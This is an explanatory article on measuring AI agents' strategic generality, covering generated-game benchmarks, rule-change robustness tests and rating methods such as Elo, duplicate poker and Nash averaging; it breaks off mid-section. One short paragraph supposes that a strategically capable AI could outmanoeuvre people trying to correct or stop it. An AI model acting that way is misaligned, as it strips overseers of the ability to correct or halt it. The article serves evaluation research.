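# Measuring strategic generality: how well AI agents adapt to unfamiliar adversarial settings

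## What is strategic generality?

Strategic generality is an AI agent's ability to do well across many unfamiliar contests, against opponents who respond, without domain-specific tuning (training, prompts, tools or software prepared for one contest). An agent here is a system that chooses actions towards a goal. Most agents in recent tests are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The term "strategic generality" has no settled definition. Researchers studying related questions use the terms general game playing, strategic reasoning, strategic competence and social intelligence, and the tests they build under those names partly overlap. The common element is an adversarial setting, in which at least one other party gains when the agent does worse and can change its behaviour in response to the agent.

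For decades, the famous results in game-playing AI came from systems that mastered one game. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could search usefully for a move only after engineers and chess experts had written much of their knowledge into it. DeepMind's AlphaZero used no human chess knowledge, but it needed the rules, millions of practice games against itself, and separate training for each of chess, shogi and Go. Libratus, the Carnegie Mellon program that beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017, started with a strategy that a supercomputer had calculated in advance for that form of poker. Meta's Cicero, which played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a strong human level in 2022, learned from records of tens of thousands of human games, including the players' messages.

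*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament in which language models played computer-generated card games. One of these games uses an eight-card deck, and each player holds three private cards and ten chips. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. At the end, a hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. A program generated these rules from a random number, so the model could not have read about the game beforehand and had to play its opponent using only the rulebook.

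### Strategies, best responses and equilibria

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the basic terms. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, one player's gain equals the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, so the game also has imperfect information, meaning that players cannot see everything relevant. Poker has imperfect information too, because some cards are hidden. A strategy is a complete plan for playing, and it may involve chance, such as playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

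Suppose an opponent follows that plan. Always playing paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages -0.25. "Always paper" is the best response, meaning the strategy with the highest average gain against a particular opponent strategy. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. The only strategy that no opponent can exploit this way is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. When both players do that, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and game theorists call such a set of strategies an equilibrium.

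In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors that value is zero, and the equilibrium strategy averages zero even against a player who always throws rock. Unlike someone solving a puzzle with a fixed solution, a good strategist has to decide how far to deviate from equilibrium to exploit an opponent's habits, knowing that the opponent may be doing the same.

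### A working definition

The obvious way to turn the idea into a number is to average over contests and over opponents:

$$G(\text{agent}) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{o \sim O(g)}\big[\,u_g(\text{agent}, o)\,\big]$$

Here *D* is a distribution of games, from which the tester draws a game *g*. *O*(*g*) is a distribution of opponents for that game, from which the tester draws an opponent *o*. The term *u* is the agent's normalised payoff in *g* against *o*, which is its winnings put on a common scale so that games with large stakes do not dominate the rest. The scaling can change the results. Shadarevian and colleagues compared the gap between the best and worst model on their eight hardest games with the gap across all fifty. The gap on the hardest games was 1.7 times as large when they counted raw chips, and 1.35 times as large when they divided each game's payoffs by how much those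 payoffs vary under random play.

The closest precedent is Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, which defines social intelligence as expected performance over a set of environments that contain other agents. They distinguish competitive social intelligence, where the other agents want the same rewards, from cooperative social intelligence, where agents share them. They stress that the result depends on which environments and agents a tester picks and how much weight each gets. For example, lions are good at predicting how zebras move but may be less able against other animals.

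*G* is relative in the same way. Shadarevian and colleagues drew their fifty main games from a family of two-player zero-sum betting games with hidden cards. A high average over that *D* is some evidence of skill at bluffing and planning under uncertainty, but very little evidence of skill at forming alliances, which need at least three players or some shared interest. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-step scale of generality, on which mastery of a closely related set of tasks, such as board games, is only the second step. Mastery of a suite of card games belongs somewhere near that step, however unusual the individual rules.

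The choice of *O* can reverse a ranking. Against the rock-loving player above, "always paper" scores 0.25 and the equilibrium strategy scores 0. Against a player who has learned to answer with scissors, "always paper" scores −1 and the equilibrium strategy still scores 0. Something similar happened with OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but according to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its release. The champions it faced in a few arranged matches were a different opponent pool from a large public searching for its weaknesses. An average also misses any opponent nobody thought to include, so some testers measure exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent can win from a strategy relative to the value of the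 game.

Choosing suitable opponents for the pool raises a circular problem. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, note that the difficulty of a contest depends on the opponent's intelligence, so a tester must know how good the opponents are before judging how good the agent is. Opponents picked at random allow a comparison of two agents but give no absolute scale. They discuss a theoretical solution, the Darwin–Wallace distribution. It starts from a population of mostly very simple agents in randomly drawn environments, replaces agents with a probability that depends on their past rewards, and repeats, so that later generations are harder opponents. Nobody can compute this directly. The practical substitute is to use existing agents of roughly known ability, and the opponents in the GENSTRAT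 tournament are the other language models.

The formula has no symbol for the preparation that the tester allows, but it should, because preparation changes what *G* measures. If an agent gets ten million practice games, *G* measures how well its developers can train it. If it gets only the rulebook and one attempt, *G* measures how well it plans from a description. If it plays a hundred rounds against the same opponent, *G* also measures how well it learns. Shadarevian and colleagues gave the models the rules, the visible history of the deal and a menu of legal actions, but no memory of earlier deals and no information about their opponents. In a side experiment against fixed programs, they told models the program's strategy, so the models only had to find the best response to it and no longer had to work out what the opponent might do. This raised their results by about 0.7 chips a game,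 compared with a gap of about three chips between the best and worst models.

A test could also allow an agent about as much practice as a person needs. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises an argument by Julian Togelius and colleagues that a general player should learn a new video game in roughly the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about poker and war. A new game prevents a model from recalling a solution but still lets it apply general strategic knowledge, which is what Shadarevian and colleagues set out to measure.

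### Two broader definitions of intelligence

*G* has a famous relative. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and wrote it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. This weighting comes from Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

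Specialists score low on this measure. Deep Blue earns a very high reward at chess, but chess carries a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter conclude that it ranks below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. They note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed.

Υ is difficult to use as a test because no program can compute *K* exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a practical test does not follow easily from the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

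Contests pose a different problem for the formula, which has no separate term for an opponent. One agent faces one environment, μ, and any opponent is part of μ, so a tester cannot keep the game the same and change only the opponent. The opponent can still adapt, since the environment's next signal may depend on everything the agent has done so far. But the formula gives little weight to environments with sophisticated opponents. If describing an opponent adds 100 bits to the program, the weight of that environment falls by a factor of about 10^30. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo say that random generation under this definition will almost never produce an environment with social behaviour. In early prototype tests in this tradition, people scored about the same as fairly simple algorithms, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of other agents may be one reason.

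Chollet objects instead to inferring intelligence from skill. He argues that developers can give a system skill at a known task either by writing their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's developers did, or by supplying unlimited training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored. With enough stored examples, it could play any video game well but would have almost no ability to handle anything else. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has encountered. The tasks must also be new to the developers, who could otherwise solve them themselves and give the system the solution.

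Chollet's argument is the best available for stating the permitted preparation alongside any value of *G*, but it deals less fully with opponents. His formal scheme counts chess as a single "task", with rules for generating situations, scoring and updating the state of play, and it treats the opponent as part of those rules. Yet the skill worth acquiring in chess or poker depends on who is playing. His proposal for reusing games comes closer to measuring strategic generality. An arbiter writes variants of a known game, keeps them from the developers, and records how much experience a system needs to reach a set level on each. The proposal averages results over games but not over opponents.

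His own benchmark, ARC, consists of coloured-grid puzzles that a test-taker must work out from a few examples, with no opponents. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude at one class of puzzle. The warning applies equally to *G* whenever *D* is a single family of games.

### Narrow benchmarks and general tests

| | Narrow benchmark | General test of strategy |
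|---|---|---|
| Task known in advance | Yes, to developers and often to the model | No, for either |
| Fixed answer | Usually, with a key for marking | No; the best move depends on the opponent |
| Responsive opponent | Usually none | Always at least one |
| Permitted preparation | Often unlimited practice on the task | General training, plus a stated allowance such as a rulebook or practice rounds |
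| What a high score licenses | Skill at this task, in the form tested | Skill at contests drawn from the same *D*, against opponents like those in *O*, after the same preparation |

Real tests combine features from different columns. A chess match has a responsive opponent but a familiar task, while ARC has unfamiliar tasks but fixed answers. The general game playing competitions that ran from 2005 to 2016 combined new rules with live opponents, well before language models could enter. Some tests only look general. Chollet observes that new levels of one video game, made with a generator that developers can run, still test a single task, and developers can practise on as many levels as they like. They could do the same with any published generator of games.

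People most often make mistakes about the last row, as the history of computer chess illustrates. In 1973 Allen Newell listed what chess demands of a person, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, which suggested that a machine champion would need all of these too. Deep Blue did not, and its builders learned mainly how to make a chess program. Chollet's explanation is that a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn chess, since nobody is born knowing it, whereas a machine can reach the same strength by another route. A test that withholds the game until the last moment blocks much of that route, but it still supports no conclusion about contests unlike those in *D*.

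Strategic generality matters for safety because an AI system that plans well in unfamiliar contests could also outmanoeuvre people trying to correct or stop it. This is one path to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it.

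## How do testers make a game that no model has seen?

A test of strategic generality needs games that neither the developers nor the model could have prepared for. Chess is a poor choice because the web holds millions of recorded games. A model trained on that text may play a sound opening because it has read the moves many times, which is little evidence of how it would handle a new game. Researchers call this problem contamination, meaning that the model's training data contains test material or close copies of it. To avoid it, testers have kept rules secret until the match, altered the rules of known games, asked language models to write new games, and assembled games at random from a stock of parts.

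### Rules sent at the start of the match

In 1992 Barney Pell wrote a program that generated chess-like games, and then another that could play them without human help. A similar idea became a public contest in 2005, when the Stanford Logic Group started an annual General Game Playing competition at the AAAI conference, a large AI meeting. The entrants were programs, and each received the rules of a game only when the match server sent them. The rules came in Game Description Language (GDL), a logical notation that every entrant could process. Rock-paper-scissors takes twelve lines:

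```
(role alice)
(role bob)
(init ready)
(beats rock scissors)
(beats scissors paper)
(beats paper rock)
(<= (legal ?p ?m) (role ?p) (true ready) (beats ?m ?n))
(<= (next (played ?p ?m)) (does ?p ?m))
(<= terminal (not (true ready)))
(<= (goal ?p 100) (true (played ?p ?m)) (true (played ?q ?n)) (beats ?m ?n))
(<= (goal ?p 50) (role ?p) (true (played alice ?m)) (true (played bob ?m)))
(<= (goal ?p 0) (true (played ?p ?m)) (true (played ?q ?n)) (beats ?n ?m))
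```

Terms with a question mark are variables, and "<=" means that the first item is true if all the items after it are true. The seventh line makes a move legal for either player if the game is "ready" and the move beats something. After the players have moved, the new state records what each played and no longer contains "ready", so the game ends. The winner gets 100 points and the loser gets 0, while a tie gives both players 50.

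An entrant could derive the legal moves and their consequences from these lines, but had to work out for itself which moves were good. The organisers usually also replaced the words with nonsense, so nobody could write a program that looked for terms such as "king" or "capture". In the first stage, they scored programs on making legal moves, gaining an advantage and finishing quickly. The best programs then played one another in increasingly complex games.

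The winners of 2005 and 2006, Cluneplayer and Fluxplayer, derived a formula for judging positions from the rules and used it to search ahead. Cadiaplayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 with Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no such formula. The program plays out the rest of the game many times, largely at random, and keeps the average result of each move. To decide which move *a* to try next, it picks the one with the highest value of

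$$\bar{x}_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

Here x̄ is the move's average result so far, *n* is how often the program has tried it, *N* is how often the program has visited the position, and *C* is a constant. The second term is large for rarely tried moves, so the program keeps checking them while spending most of its time on promising ones. This kind of tree search became the usual method among later entrants.

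Nobody could train for a particular game in this format, because the rules arrived just before play. But a computer can execute GDL rules, so a program could simulate any line of play exactly and as fast as its hardware allowed, an advantage people rarely have in a new contest. A good result therefore showed skill at searching with a perfect model of the game. The original language also could not express dice or hidden cards, which ruled out poker, and new games appeared only as fast as people wrote them.

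The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), which began in 2014, applied the idea to two-dimensional arcade games, some based on titles from the 1980s. Its organisers used a similar notation, Video Game Description Language, and held the final on games that entrants could not access beforehand. In the original track, an agent received no written rules but could try out actions in a simulator before committing to one. Later tests withhold the simulator as well. Most games were single-player, so they tested adaptation to new rules much more than adaptation to an opponent.

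### Changed rules in familiar games

Altering a known game takes less work than inventing one, and it gives the tester a baseline because the same players can play both versions. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) altered the iterated prisoner's dilemma and two-player Texas hold'em poker, testing thirty programs on the first and ten on the second. All forty programs followed fixed strategies that could not adjust to the new rules.

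In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Under the normal payoffs in these experiments, both get 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated version, the same players meet repeatedly, here for 100 rounds, so a strategy can respond to the opponent's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The changes in the twenty altered versions ranged from multiplying every payoff by 100 to reversing the order of the payoffs.

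Kejriwal and colleagues played every program against every other and put the results on a scale on which the two players' scores add to 1. Write *A*⁻(*i*, *m*) for the score of program *i* against program *m* under the normal rules, and *A*⁺ for the score under rule change *j*. With *n* programs, their two metrics are

$$r_i^{(j)} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m\neq i} A_j^{+}(i,m)$$

$$\text{Impact}(j) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq m}\big|A_j^{+}(i,m)-A^{-}(i,m)\big|$$

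Per-agent robustness, *r*, is a program's average score after the change. Global impact is how far the change moved the typical match result, in either direction.

In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the payoffs most affected the strategies of always cooperating and always defecting. Their average scores ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the payoffs, while the scores of tit-for-tat and its variants varied little. For 27 of the 30 programs, scores under the altered payoffs differed from the normal score at the 99% confidence level. The five poker changes generally had less effect. Swapping the players' hands before the showdown had an impact of about 0.09, and allowing only "all-in" or "fold" after the first three shared cards were dealt had an impact of about 0.07. Reshuffling the ranking of hands, reshuffling the ranking of cards and removing every card below ten had smaller effects.

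Changing a game's rules does not always change the best way to play it. Multiplying every payoff by 100 left all the results identical, as it should, because the better choice in each situation stayed the same. A tester who changes the rules therefore has to check that a good player would now play differently.

The metrics can also miss changes that matter. In one altered version, two players who make the same choice get 60 each, and two who make different choices get 20,000 each. The choice greatly affects what the players earn, but both always earn the same amount, so every program's relative score was exactly 0.5. Kejriwal and colleagues mistakenly conclude that the choice of strategy had become irrelevant to the payoff. In poker, the program that acted at random had the highest average robustness. Kejriwal and colleagues attribute this to the program having no pattern for a rule change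 to disrupt. But their robustness metric does not subtract the score under normal rules, and the random player was strong there too. One of the two most elaborate programs finished with only 24% of the money against it.

None of the forty programs was a language model, so the experiments show what an agent loses by playing as before, but not how well an agent that could read the new rules would adapt. An altered version of a classic game tests whether a language model can override habits from the original. It offers weak protection against contamination, though, because the model can still succeed by remembering ordinary poker wherever the change doesn't affect the best move.

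### Games written by language models

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model, OpenAI's o1, invent the games for their benchmark, gg-bench. The model wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player, turn-based games, along with a program to run each game and a description of what each numbered move meant. The whole set cost $1,162. In one of the games, Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13 and may not claim a square next to one already taken. A player wins by leaving the other without a move.

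Most of the games failed the checks that followed. Verma and colleagues discarded programs that crashed and games with too many possible moves. They also had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, play the games, and removed any that took more than 100 moves or an hour and a half, since many programs did not detect when somebody had won.

An invented game has no experienced players, so the testers had to make opponents too. They trained an agent for each game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each agent practised for a million steps, mostly against earlier versions of itself, and the testers saved copies at four points during training. In matches, the agent simulated 100 continuations before each move.

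The last filter checked that each opponent was beatable. For each game, Verma and colleagues played the four saved versions against one another and found the most lopsided pairing. They kept the game only if the stronger version won more than 80% of the time, and they made the weaker version the language models' opponent. This left 126 games, in which the stronger versions won 91% of the time on average. The opponents were therefore well short of perfect, and a perfect player would have plenty of room to win. Each language model received the rulebook, the state of the board and a list of legal moves, and played every game 30 times. The best of the seven models tested in 2025 was o1 itself, which won 36% of the time.

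The filters also changed the mix of games. Combat games fell from 31% of the original 1,000 to 9% of the final set, while number games rose from 20% to 37%, probably because arithmetic rules are easier to program correctly. A benchmark built this way contains only games that one model can both invent and implement. When Verma and colleagues used GPT-4o to invent the games instead, only 10 of 1,000 passed the filters, and 8 of those were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe. The researchers expect stronger models to keep producing harder games as the old ones become too easy.

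Verma and colleagues checked ten of the final games by hand and found that the code matched the rules in all ten. The sample was small, and even if a fifth of the 126 games were faulty, ten games chosen at random would all be sound about one time in ten.

A newly written game can still have an old solution. In Isolation, the first player wins by claiming the middle square and then mirroring the opponent's every move. The game is essentially Dawson's chess, a puzzle from the 1930s, and mirroring is a standard trick in recreational mathematics. A model that knows the trick needs no new strategy. Verma and colleagues ran plagiarism-detection software on the games' code, but only to compare the games with one another. They leave the question of how original the games are to future work.

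### Games built from a random seed

The GENSTRAT generator depends less on what a language model invents. Shadarevian and colleagues built it from parts such as dealing, betting, peeking at cards, stealing or swapping them, and holding auctions. The generator starts with a phase graph, which maps the game's stages and the conditions that determine which stage comes next. It then draws the details, including ranks and suits, hand sizes, the order of betting, side bets and how hands score at the end. Each part has a description in English, and the generator joins these descriptions into a rulebook. An integer called the seed fixes all the random choices, so anyone with the seed and the stored settings can rebuild the game exactly. Testers can also turn up a complexity setting to get more branches and unusual features.

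Many random combinations make poor games. Shadarevian and colleagues simulated 2,000 deals of each game with players who moved at random, and rejected the game in any of these cases:

- the deals averaged more than ten moves per player;
- one seat won more than 65% of the deals that had a winner;
- more than 40% of the conditions in the rules held almost always or almost never;
- more than 20% of the phases came up in fewer than 5% of deals;
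- the rules contained a branch that could never occur.

The testers tried 12,351 seeds and accepted 2,000, about one in six. The limit on moves keeps matches practical to run, but it also excludes long games from the benchmark.

The testers chose fifty of the 2,000 games by farthest-point sampling. They ran a quick simulation of each game to get six numbers, such as its size and how sensitive it was to hidden information, and used these as coordinates. They then added games one at a time, each time picking the game whose distance to the nearest already chosen game was largest. This spreads the selection over the whole range of games, but it picks unusual games more often than the generator produces them, so an average over the fifty is not an estimate of the average over everything the generator can produce.

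Seed 4643, the game with eight cards and a penalty for kings, is an example of a generated game. The deck holds the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Both players ante three chips, and some hands give a player a hidden role with a free look at one of the opponent's cards. Alice gets the role if her three cards are all the same suit, which happens in one deal out of seven. Bob gets it if his cards are all hearts or include at least two clubs, which happens in four deals out of seven.

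The players then have a round of betting with stakes of any size. If nobody folds and both players have more than three chips left, each may risk a chip for another look, then both draw a card and bet again with a fixed stake of one chip. If either player then holds a pair, both secretly choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff", and the combination decides who pays whom. If Alice holds a king, each player may swap a random card with the other before the showdown.

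Poker habits mislead players in this game. A king counts 13 minus the penalty of 3, so it is worth no more than a ten, and the best three-card hand is two jacks and a queen. The draw matters even more, because the opening deal uses six of the eight cards and the draw takes the last two. Each player then holds four cards and can work out that the opponent has the other four. Just before the draw, a player can risk a chip for an extra look, but the look is worthless because the draw gives the same information anyway. A player who notices this also knows that any bluff against a careful opponent has to come in the first round. None of this is in the rulebook, so a model has to infer it from the size of the deck and the order of the steps.

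Bob is more likely to get a free look, which may give him an advantage that the 65% check cannot detect because random players ignore what they see. Shadarevian and colleagues deal with such imbalances by having each model play both seats under the same random conditions.

After choosing the fifty games, they measured them on five axes, using simulated play and no results from language models.

| Axis | What it measures | How they estimated it | Percentile of seed 4643 |
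|---|---|---|---|
| State space | How many distinct situations a player can face | Count the situations that arise in 3,000 deals of random play | 82nd |
| Temporal contingency | How much the choice between moves depends on unseen cards and later play | Replay each move under many possible continuations | 88th |
| Opponent dependence | How much the choice between moves depends on who the opponent is | Compare the moves' relative payoffs across opponents | 44th |
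| Private information | How much a player gains by planning around its own cards | Compare two search programs, only one of which plans around its own hand | 46th |
| Precision | How much a small mistake costs | Compare the best move with its neighbours, such as a slightly larger bet | 48th |

Temporal contingency needs more explanation, because it turned out to separate strong models from weak ones best. At each sampled decision, the simulation tries every legal move in the same 360 contexts. A context combines one arrangement of the unseen cards, one opponent and one way of playing the rest of the deal. The variance of the results then splits into three parts:

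$$V_{\text{total}} = V_a + V_c + V_{a\times c}$$

The first part comes from some moves being better on average, the second from some contexts being more favorable whatever the player does, and the third from moves that do better in some contexts than in others. Temporal contingency is the third part's share of the total, averaged over decisions. A high value does not prove that a game requires planning. For example, Shadarevian and colleagues describe a one-move game in which the player bets on a hidden coin. The better bet depends entirely on the coin, so the game gets the maximum score of 1, even though there is nothing to plan.

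The opponent axis is limited in a different way because its simulated opponents were weak. They were a player that moved at random and the better half of 200 randomly drawn strategies. In a related check, the interaction between the two players' strategies accounted for a median of only 0.06% of the variance in results, so it hardly matters which weak opponent a player faces. Skilled opponents may differ in ways that matter more.

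Audits found that 34 of the 50 generated rulebooks left out or misstated a detail, such as whether an auction prize let the winner look at a random card. Later checks found a bug in the game engine that affected about 1% of matches. Shadarevian and colleagues corrected the faults and reran the games where these were most likely to matter, and no model moved by more than one place in the ranking. They also had a language model rebuild each game from its rulebook alone, so that any difference from the engine would point to an error. When they planted harmful rule changes in the engine, this method caught 66 of 68, which is much stronger evidence of correct rules than a hand check of ten games.

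### What "unseen" rules out

A fresh seed makes it very unlikely that a model has seen the exact game before. The model can still use what it learned in training about betting and bluffing. This suits the aim of Shadarevian and colleagues as long as that knowledge is general. If models did well only because the games resemble poker, the benchmark would measure something much narrower.

To test whether strong models won by recognising poker, the researchers calculated how far each game lies from Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two miniature games long used in research. The strong models' lead grew with distance, by 0.26 to 0.35 chips a game for each standard deviation, whereas recognition should have made the ranking clearest in the games closest to these two. Once the researchers controlled for the five axes, distance predicted almost nothing. They also had ten models play ten generated card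 games with no betting. The models' ranking in these games correlated at 0.83 with their ranking in the betting games (1 would mean the same order). Six other games on the same engine, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, gave correlations between 0.66 and 0.88.

These results are good evidence that models do more than recognise poker, but they do not show how much poker knowledge helps. If the strong models were all trained on the same poker books, that knowledge may improve their play by a similar amount and leave their ranking unchanged. A more direct test would have a model play the same game twice, once with poker terms such as "ante", "call" and "showdown", and once with nonsense words like those in the Stanford competition.

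Games also stop being unseen once testers publish them, because later models may train on the rulebooks and the records of play. Testers can respond by drawing new games from the same generator. Shadarevian and colleagues drew ten new games and predicted each model's strength before any match. The results followed the predicted order at a correlation of 0.96, so memorised solutions to the original fifty games are unlikely to explain the ranking. New games do not help against developers who practise on the generator itself, so testers would have to keep it private or switch to a family of games that developers did not expect.

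## How is strength scored when the result depends on the opponent?

A model that wins 60% of its matches against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 45% against strong ones. Testers usually account for this by fitting ratings, which estimate each model's strength from its results and the strength of its opponents. The ratings still depend on which opponents were in the pool, and can miss a weakness that none of them exploited.

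### Ratings from wins and from chips

Most rating systems for games build on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each player *i* a positive strength γ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}, \qquad R_i = 400\log_{10}\gamma_i$$

The number *R* is an Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, who designed a rating system for chess players. Testers choose the strengths that make the recorded results most likely, counting a draw as half a win. Each player's expected total score against the opponents it met then equals its actual total.

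In a chess tournament on Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform for matches between language models, every pair of models played 40 games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 1325 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 933 for GPT-5.2. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the platform's 400-point scale, on which this 392-point gap means that Gemini's strength is about 9.5 times GPT-5.2's. Gemini's expected score against GPT-5.2 is therefore 1/(1 + 10^−0.98), or about 0.905 per game, which is about 36 points over 40 games. Each rating has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±100 points. If the true gap were 100 points smaller or larger, the expected score would be 0.84 or 0.94.

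Only differences between ratings matter, so testers can set the zero point anywhere. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the rating of the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0, which put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 189. The larger chess pool of Plomecka and colleagues did not include DeepSeek, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last, so its rating there is 0. The two ratings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't be compared because they are measured from different zero points.

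A win counts the same in this model whether it is narrow or crushing. In the GENSTRAT tournament, Shadarevian and colleagues kept the margin by fitting

$$y_s = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \varepsilon_s, \qquad \sum_m \alpha_m = 0$$

Here *y* is the margin in match *s*, the chips model *i* gains minus the chips model *j* gains. α is a model's strength, and ε covers luck and anything else the strengths do not explain. A model that wins 3 chips has a margin of 6, because its opponent loses 3. If two models' strengths differ by 3, the stronger model should therefore take about 1.5 chips per deal from the weaker one.

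Models can rank differently by wins than by chips. When Shadarevian and colleagues refitted their data using wins instead of chips, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.77. In Game Arena's poker tournament, Grok 4 had the third-highest winnings of ten models but a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, because it won very heavily against a few of them. The testers in both tournaments told the models to maximise expected winnings, so chips are the fairer measure of how well they did their task. But a model can raise its chip score by winning more from weak opponents without getting any better against strong ones.

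### Taking out luck and role

A weak poker player can win for a long time on good cards. To reduce the effect of luck, testers have two models play a fixed sequence of deals, then replay it with the seats and cards swapped. If a model's skill is worth *s* chips and its cards in the first run are worth *c*, it wins about *s* + *c* the first time and *s* − *c* the second, for an average of about *s*.

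This method, called duplicate poker, is standard in tournaments between poker programs. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used it for every pair of models, with 10,000 deals played twice. Some luck remains, because the models bet differently the second time and build up different estimates of each other's play over the hands. Even after GPT-5.2 had played 180,000 hands, the 95% interval for its winnings ran from 40 to 54 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

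Plomecka and colleagues measured how much the swapping helps. Accounting for which matches shared the same deals shrank the confidence intervals by 10% in poker and 12% in a bargaining game. The gain is modest, perhaps because a poker match on the platform lasts 100 hands, so some of the luck averages out before the match counts as a win or a loss.

In team games, luck also enters through the role a player draws. Game Arena's version of Werewolf has eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves and remove a player each night. The other six try to identify the werewolves and vote them out during the day. Among the six, the Seer can check one player's role each night and the Doctor can protect one player. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested the rules by having a single model play all eight seats for 500 games. The village side won 73% of the time under the usual rules and 57% after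 they changed the rules to make the game fairer. Because the same model played every seat, the difference from 50% came from the roles. A model that drew the werewolf role more often than its rivals would look worse than it is.

The remedy is to calculate each model's win rate separately as werewolf, Seer, Doctor and villager, and to compare models only within the same role. This also shows where a model is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, for example, did worse as the Seer, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues take as a sign that they had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion. A villager's result still depends on five teammates, so the testers assigned roles randomly over 31,472 games to even this out. They also compared teams that differed in only one member to estimate that member's contribution more directly.

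### Cycles and copies in the opponent pool

The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a single strength, so it cannot represent cases where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Three players form such a cycle if one always throws rock, one always throws paper, and one always throws scissors. The fitted model gives all three the same rating and predicts an even contest between any two, although the winner of every match is certain.

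Copies of one opponent distort the ratings more. Suppose the pool holds one rock player, one paper player and eight scissors players, and everyone plays everyone else once. Rock wins eight of its nine matches, and paper wins one. The best-fitting ratings put rock 342 points above scissors and 684 points above paper. A gap of 684 points implies a 98% chance that rock beats paper, but rock loses that match every time.

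Pools of language models may well contain near-copies, since developers release several versions of each model. The 39 models that Plomecka and colleagues rated come from only four companies. Cycles seem to be less of a problem so far. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycle among the eight models in their full set of Werewolf games. Random samples of 1,000 of those games contained about two cycles each, so a cycle in a small tournament may just be noise. Shadarevian and colleagues found that direct results agreed with the overall ranking for 41 of 47 pairs, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant.

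Even without a cycle, a single matchup can go against the ranking. GPT-5 mini finished last in Game Arena's poker tournament, far behind everyone else, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. This may be because GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands as first player, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded to 44% of such raises, more often than any other model. Constant raising is generally a poor strategy, but it works well against an opponent that folds too much.

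### Ratings based on an equilibrium

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a way to stop copies from affecting the result. Imagine two people who each pick an agent from the pool, and each earns what their agent wins against the other's. This is itself a zero-sum game, and in equilibrium each person picks agent *j* with some probability *p*. The method, called Nash averaging after the economist's term Nash equilibrium, rates each agent by its average result against that mixture:

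$$r_i = \sum_j p_j A_{ij}$$

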